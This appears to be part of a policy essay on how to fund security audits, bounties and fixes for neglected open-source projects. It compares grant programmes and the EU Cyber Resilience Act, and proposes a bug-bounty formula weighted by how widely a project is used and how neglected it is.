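Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* asks applicants to explain why their project is critical, assuming the fund knows very little about it. Recipients then publish monthly reports, attend monthly meetings and write three blog posts. A foundation with staff can do this easily, but a volunteer might spend much of their free time on it. Most of the money has gone to organisations. In 2024 the fund helped staff security teams at what OpenSSF called "10 of the most important open source organizations", including the Python Software Foundation.

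Grants to organisations can still help small projects. Alpha-Omega's *AO Quarterly Report 2025 Q3* (2025) describes the Rust Foundation's work on crates.io, the main collection of Rust packages, including a safer way for developers to publish new versions. Any package there can use it without applying for a grant. Omega, the fund's other arm, aims to search at least 10,000 widely deployed projects with automated tools, and those projects don't need to apply either. Of Alpha-Omega's plans, this one comes closest to what neglected projects need, but the fund's 2025 results are mainly grants and individual audits.

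GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives each project $10,000 and a three-week security course. Maintainers receive $6,000 during the course and the rest after checks at six and 12 months. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that the fund had supported 138 projects and 219 maintainers by its third session. That is only about 1.6 maintainers per project, so the fund probably reaches small teams better than Alpha-Omega does.

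The companies that pay into GitHub's fund can refer projects to it, which again favours software that important organisations already use. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* lists the 50 projects in the fourth session, 12 of which were AI software. One of these was OpenClaw, which GitHub invited because it was the site's fastest-growing project. The results GitHub reports are mostly better practices, such as maintainers switching on security features, which are weaker evidence than fixed flaws.

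Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency comes closest to looking for neglected software. It judges projects by how widely other technologies use them, how much they matter to sectors such as health care, and how "vulnerable" they are, which Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, explains as underfunded. In 2023 the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the agency, found some projects through its own research as well as through applications. But the agency's *Applications Open* suggests that applicants name notable projects or organisations that rely on their work, and maintainers of a little-known library often don't know who relies on it.

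| Scheme | Money | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTIF audits, 2025 | $2.8 million | 49 | $57,000 |
| Alpha-Omega, 2025 | $5.8 million | 14 | $414,000 |
| GitHub's fund, four sessions | About $1.9 million | 188 | $10,000 |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, all years | Over €32 million | 87 investments | About €370,000 |
| EU Next Generation Internet, since 2018 | About €190 million | Over 1,700 | About €110,000 |

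The German totals come from Fast Wonder Blog and the EU totals from the European Commission. The EU programme pays small developers to build internet technology and isn't mainly about security, but it shows that a public funder can support well over a thousand small projects. Even if all 188 of GitHub's projects were on De Wachter and colleagues' reach ranking, they would make up less than 5% of its 4,245 projects.

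The Open Source Endowment has the best selection rule for neglected projects and probably the least money. Its *Grants* explains that its scripts combine more than 20 sources of data on downloads, dependencies and existing funding. The endowment excludes projects with company ties and uses nominations only to check whether its model has missed something. Its first round supported four projects.

### Duties for companies that sell software

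The EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't wait for projects to apply, because it puts duties on manufacturers that sell software and connected devices. The Act, Regulation 2024/2847, came into force on December 10, 2024, and its duties begin in stages:

- Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.
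- From December 11, 2027, they must also test their products regularly, fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years, and take care over the components they build in.

Under the main rules, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell its maintainer and share the code of any fix it has written. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Organisations that support commercially used open-source projects over the long term, which the Act calls stewards, need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined. Volunteers who don't make a business of their code generally have no duties.

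Up to a thousand companies would therefore have a legal reason to examine a library used in a thousand products, however obscure it is. This incentive tracks how widely a library is used better than any of the grant schemes do, but the companies might all run the same AI auditor and send the same report to the same volunteer. Some may find it cheaper to replace a small library with a better-known one. The main duties don't start for another year, so nobody can yet tell which response will be common.

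### Sharing one queue

Duplicate reports are already a problem without the Act. OpenSSL's security inbox now receives about 70 messages a month, up from about nine, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicates.

Companies announced at least five joint responses between May and July 2026. Project Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, focuses on the package versions that Red Hat's business customers run, and another group serves the financial sector. The US government started Gold Eagle, its own clearing house for reports, in July.

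Akrites, which the Linux Foundation set up in June with members including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the only one of these schemes with an explicit plan for abandoned projects. Members contribute engineers and money to a shared team that collects reports, removes duplicates, prepares fixes and coordinates publication. If a critical package has no active maintainer, the Linux Foundation promises that Akrites will act as maintainer of last resort. The plan doesn't cover projects whose only maintainer is exhausted but still active.

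Members will probably first notice the packages their own companies use. A cloud provider and a bank use a lot of open-source software, but possibly not the field sensors on a farm. Five groups that each coordinate reports could also recreate the duplication they want to end. On the Openwall mailing list, one contributor feared that Akrites would run in parallel with the private list where Linux distributions already prepare fixes. Another replied that the two work at different stages.

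Akrites intends to judge itself by how many patches users install, not by how many it publishes, according to SecurityWeek. The number of installed patches is a much better measure than the number of flaws found, but harder to collect.

### A bounty weighted by reach and neglect

Bounties draw researchers towards the targets that pay most, so a sponsor could deliberately pay more for flaws in neglected projects. A simple version would be

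reward = $50 × √(installations ÷ 10,000) × *N*

*N* is 1 for a project with both continuous fuzzing and a recent published audit, 2 for one with only one of them, and 4 for one with neither. The projects in this table are invented.

| Project | Installations | *N* | Reward for a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous encryption library | 100 million | 1 | $5,000 |
| Quiet compression library | 4 million | 4 | $4,000 |
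| Hobby game | 10,000 | 4 | $200 |

The square root is meant to overpay for smaller projects. Kleinberg and Oren's result suggests this correction when researchers crowd into the biggest project. If a serious flaw costs about $1,280 to find, as in OpenAI's kernel run, it would be profitable to search the quiet library but not the game.

People would try to game the formula. Bots can inflate download counts, so the sponsor should prefer measures that are harder to fake, such as the number of Debian packages that depend on a library. Someone could also plant a flaw under one name and report it under another, since the xz attack showed that a tired maintainer may accept a stranger's help. Paying only for flaws that were in the code before the sponsor announced the bounty would remove the incentive to plant new ones. This rule would also suit old libraries, whose problem is the flaws that have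 built up over years, which the Internet Governance Project, a research group, calls the "stock". Ordinary bounties deal better with new flaws.

*N* is the easiest part to manipulate, because anyone who has audited a project privately has a reason to keep quiet about it. The sponsor could fix each project's *N* for a year and pay a small fee for any unsuccessful search that someone else can rerun. Paying for these searches would also create a public record of them, which the CVE catalogue lacks. An old audit shouldn't count for much. Patch the Planet found nine new vulnerabilities in four days in a project that had been audited the year before.

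A larger problem is that the bounty could pay for reports of flaws nobody can fix. If maintainers repaired 12% of the flaws, as they have with those Anthropic reported, a $4,000 reward would cost the sponsor about $33,000 for every flaw fixed. The unfixed flaws would add to a backlog that would be useful to attackers. The sponsor could stop accepting reports on a project while, say, five flaws remain unfixed. For an abandoned project, it would first have to find someone to release fixes, perhaps through Akrites.

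Someone also has to fund the audits. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and prevents $1 million of losses, spread evenly over 1,000 companies that use a library. The companies together save 20 times the cost of the audit, but each saves only $1,000, so none has a reason to pay for it alone. Voluntary pools are fragile, as the Internet Bug Bounty's sponsors showed. Tax funding avoids this problem, which is the argument for the German agency and for copying it across the EU. Linux Magazine's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Gains Traction* describes the EU plan. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has also asked for such a fund, and warns that components without maintenance money may end up orphaned.

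### Paying for accepted fixes

The sponsor could instead pay the finder $1,000 when somebody confirms the flaw, and $3,000 more when the project releases a fix. At the same 12% repair rate, each fixed flaw would cost about $11,000, a third as much as before. The repair rate would probably rise too, since part of the money could go to the maintainer who writes the fix.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays one bounty for a valid vulnerability report and another to the project when it fixes the flaw, according to its *Sovereign Tech Resilience FAQ*. The bounty platform YesWeHack checks the reports first. Fast Wonder Blog reported that the programme had found over 175 vulnerabilities in 32 technologies. The agency selects the participating projects and can't pay them for anything beyond the fixes, so a project has to be reasonably well maintained to benefit.

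Paying maintainers for fixes also gives them a reason to accept bad ones. The Internet Governance Project describes a test on 63 crashes by Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI contest. The best AI system produced correct patches for about 71% of the crashes. For another 20% or so, its patches passed every automatic check but were wrong. Some enlarged a block of memory to stop an overflow without correcting the calculation that caused it. More than one in five of the patches that passed the checks were therefore faulty, and a maintainer who is paid only for accepting patches has less reason to look closely. Paying the same for a reasoned rejection as for an acceptance would remove that incentive and reward the maintainer's judgement, which is now the scarce resource.

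In *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, a report published by the German agency, Ellis and Bollampalli recommend "Bounty Last, not First". They think bounties can help mature projects, but that funders should pay for general maintenance before inviting strangers to look for flaws. This seems right for most neglected projects. A weighted bounty makes sense only after somebody has taken responsibility for the library, and by then the library is much less neglected.

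### Is auditing the wrong tool?

Some people would spend the money on something other than audits. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argues that finding and disclosing flaws while ignoring projects' ability to respond is likely to fail. It points to the Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025 and the Miasma attack of June 2026, in which malicious packages copied themselves through open-source collections. The attackers targeted maintainers' accounts and the systems that release code, so auditing the packages would have done little to stop them. Safer publishing of the kind the Rust Foundation introduced might have helped.

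Safer programming languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors, so they could remove many flaws without anyone having to find them. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in five years, after it began writing most new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. But neglected libraries get little new code, so somebody would have to replace them. Alpha-Omega has supported Rust replacements for software that encrypts connections and decodes video.

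AI makes it easier to replace neglected software. OpenAI reports that its models helped engineers in Patch the Planet compare how several implementations of a protocol handled the same inputs, in days instead of weeks or months. The same method could test whether a rewritten library behaves like the old one. But the new library needs a maintainer as much as the original did, and its users have to switch. Rewriting Log4j in a memory-safe language wouldn't have prevented its flaw, because it was already written in Java, which prevents most memory errors.

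Using fewer dependencies requires nothing from maintainers. Removing a package also removes its undiscovered flaws, and many popular packages are short enough to replace easily. The farm-work app with 1,741 dependencies would probably gain more from cutting some of them than from an audit of any one. OpenSSF similarly thinks AI has changed the speed of attacks and fixes but not the basic advice to expose as little code as possible.

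The evidence is strongest for faster updates, since most recorded attacks use known flaws. For a single company, they are almost certainly a better use of money than audits, because at OSTIF's 2025 prices $50,000 of auditing yields only about one finding of medium severity or worse.

A public fund can have more reason to audit than a single company does. An update protects the company that installs it, while a fix to a library can protect everyone who uses it, so an audit is worth more when the library is widely used. Cheap AI searches also strengthen the case for auditing, provided the money they save goes to repair. Updates can deliver only fixes that exist, and replacing an old library in thousands of products could take many years. Until then, those products depend on someone to search the old code and someone else to release fixes.
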